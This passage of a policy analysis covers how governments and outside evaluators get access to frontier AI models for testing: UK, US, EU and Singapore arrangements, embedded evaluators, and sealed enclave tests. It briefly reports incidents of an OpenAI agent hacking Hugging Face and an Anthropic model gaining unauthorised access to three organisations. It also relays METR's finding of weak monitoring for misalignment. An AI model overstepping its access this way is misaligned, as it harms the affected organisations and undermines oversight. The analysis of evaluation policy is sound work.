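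Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the launch announcement, which described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could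 withhold new AI models*).

In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the White House order. That fits the launch announcement, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. The policy also seems to have changed or been applied unevenly. AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic was limiting it to selected US organisations. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a British government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Astra was released in the same week as Mythos 5.1, and US officials may have finished reviewing it by then.

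The White House soon changed its mind. US developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to an October 11 Telegraph report summarized by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities with the safeguards off, which suggests that OpenAI is still cooperating. But the reversal doesn't require companies to share their models.

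AISI could not compel Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, and the British government did not publicly criticise the company. The institute could still have tested Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows. Ticong notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for a company to change its safeguards before launch.

Commentators disagreed about how to respond to the refusal. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so Britain shouldn't count on AISI beyond the next two years. If McBride is right, a British testing law would help with models companies want to sell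 in Britain, but much less with any that Washington wants to keep in the United States.

### American agreements and American pressure

The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, its parent agency, NIST, announced the institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which provided for access to major new models before and after release. Like AISI's arrangements, these agreements were voluntary.

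But the US government has other ways to pressure a company. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company had to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. ITPro reports that, to end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access.

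Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with US testers even without a legal duty. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration had begun choosing which organisations could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

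Outsiders can't easily tell how voluntary the system is, because the government has kept some of the arrangements private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports similar worries about the administration's AI security framework. If CAISI ran a sealed test under these conditions, the enclave could produce a signed score, but the public might never learn about the test.

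### Europe's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. It can do so in two situations:

- The AI Office wants to check whether a company is following the Act, and the information it has obtained from the company isn't enough.
- The AI Office is investigating whether one of the most capable models poses a risk across the Union, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

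The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface software ordinarily uses to send prompts to a model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Each request must state the legal basis, reasons, deadline and possible fine. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

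The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, describes the office's first steps. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had already decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use.

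These are requests for information, not for access to a model, but inadequate answers could lead to an Article 92 evaluation. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal did not change the Article 92 power, but sought to make the AI Office responsible for AI products as well when the same company makes the product and the underlying model. That would suit a test of the biology filter and the model together.

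An enclave would probably count as an "appropriate technical means", since the phrase is broad and the Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets. But the Commission chooses what to request, so a developer could not insist on a sealed test if the Commission had good reason to ask for source code.

An enclave would benefit the AI Office mainly by keeping the office's prompts secret. The law can make a company answer prompts through an API, but the company would then know what the prompts were. The office would also need a rule for disagreements over the evaluation program's code. It could treat a company's unexplained refusal to approve the program as a failure to provide access.

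The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, so the AI Office would have a weaker case for demanding access to a model before release if only US organisations can use it. The Office might argue that Mythos 5.1 was already on the market because Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model, but a company could challenge that argument in court.

European officials have also relied on negotiation so far. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. By the time testing began, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still couldn't use.

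The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Hurel and colleagues explain that signatories promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. But the code doesn't define "sufficient", so a company and an evaluator can easily disagree about what it requires.

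### Singapore's reliance on partners

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a research partnership. Its *About Us* page says that the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the technical work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA also sets baseline policy and deals with other countries' institutes.

The institute develops testing tools and runs joint tests with foreign partners. For example, it worked with Canada's institute to examine whether AI graders judge answers consistently across languages. It does not mention any power to demand a company's model.

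The institute's best argument to a developer is that it can find problems the company might miss, such as answers that are harmful only in a particular language or culture. A sealed test like the Gemini trial is therefore a good fit, but a company less interested in Southeast Asian users than Google is could refuse.

### Putting the evaluators inside the company

In October and November 2026, two developers tried letting selected outsiders work inside their companies instead of keeping evaluators away from company secrets.

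On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two specialise in understanding how AI models work. Each of the four has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

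The company's right to redact is reasonable in principle, since a report could reveal a security flaw or a training method. It becomes a problem if the company can remove the evidence behind a criticism and leave only the conclusion. One safeguard is to let evaluators say whether they think each redaction was justified. Anthropic similarly asked everyone who read the redacted material in an April 2026 risk report to comment on whether it should have been redacted.

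Delaying a report can matter as much as redacting it. If a company postpones a critical report until after a launch, customers and regulators can't act on it beforehand. A fixed maximum delay, with an exception for unpatched security flaws, would limit this.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's power, because a government bank examiner has legal powers and the bank can't end the inspection, while METR is a nonprofit working under an agreement with the company it is examining.

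METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on October 20, shows what outsiders can learn from private material. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it had confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or training.

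METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A sealed test could not have produced that finding, because the model's weights don't record the quality of a company's monitoring, how quickly staff respond to a warning, or whether managers ignored an earlier result. But an institute can't learn from METR's review how the model would answer 1,000 biology prompts that no one at Anthropic has seen.

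Embedded staff could make a sealed test more convincing by reading the hidden inference code or checking that the weights loaded into the enclave were the ones the company planned to release. This would work best if the institute had its own agreement with the staff and the company couldn't redact what they reported about the code or weights.

Embedding is less promising for foreign governments. The June export controls applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, so moving a British evaluator into Anthropic's office would not have avoided them.

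### Would a sealed test persuade a reluctant developer?

Supporters of sealed tests hope that protecting the weights will remove developers' main reason to refuse access. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. They also quote a UK government paper that attributes evaluators' difficulties to worries about commercial secrets, security and privacy, and to the lack of an established way to share information. A well-tested enclave procedure could help with all of these problems.

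Offering a sealed test would also make it harder for a company to hide its real reason for refusing, such as concern about a bad score or a delayed launch. If it cited theft, it would have to explain why the protection isn't good enough.

But this argument is much weaker when an institute only sends prompts and reads answers, because the weights already stay on the developer's servers. A sealed version of the test gives the developer little extra protection and may add some risk by putting the weights on a machine that also runs someone else's code. The institute gets most of the benefit, because it can use prompts it would otherwise keep to itself. The developer benefits more when the alternative is letting the institute examine the model's internals, which is why enclaves that release selected internal signals matter here.

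The Mythos 5.1 case also casts doubt on whether fear of theft is the main reason for refusing access. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models under existing arrangements, and the White House said it was concerned about who got the model first. An enclave might have helped a little, because AISI could not have used the model to search for flaws in US systems if only a score left the machine. But a realistic hacking test needs tools and long transcripts, and the US government might still have wanted to go first.

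Critics could reasonably worry that sealed tests will replace deeper access. Suppose a developer now gives an institute early versions of a model, details of its filters and three weeks with its engineers. It could instead offer a sealed run of 1,000 prompts, which takes a few hours and produces an official-looking signed score. Since the EU code doesn't define "sufficient" access, companies might try to make this the standard. An institute with a small budget might accept, and the public would probably not notice that it had less access than before.

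METR's review makes that worry more serious, because the private examples made Anthropic's safeguards look worse. A developer with weak monitoring would have good reason to prefer a test that doesn't cover monitoring.

There is no clear evidence yet that a company has used a sealed test to withdraw deeper access. Whether an institute should accept a sealed test depends on what access it already has. For Singapore's institute, which has no known power to demand a model, a sealed test is better than sending its prompts to the developer or not testing at all. AISI would be wrong to trade early models and safeguard details for a sealed test.

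An institute can reduce the risk by agreeing in writing that a sealed test adds to its existing access rather than replacing any of it. The agreement should list the model versions, documents and staff time that the developer will provide, and how long before release it will provide them. For each major launch, the institute should also publish whether it asked for access and what it received. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper. Regular publication would make refusals visible even in countries where they carry no penalty.
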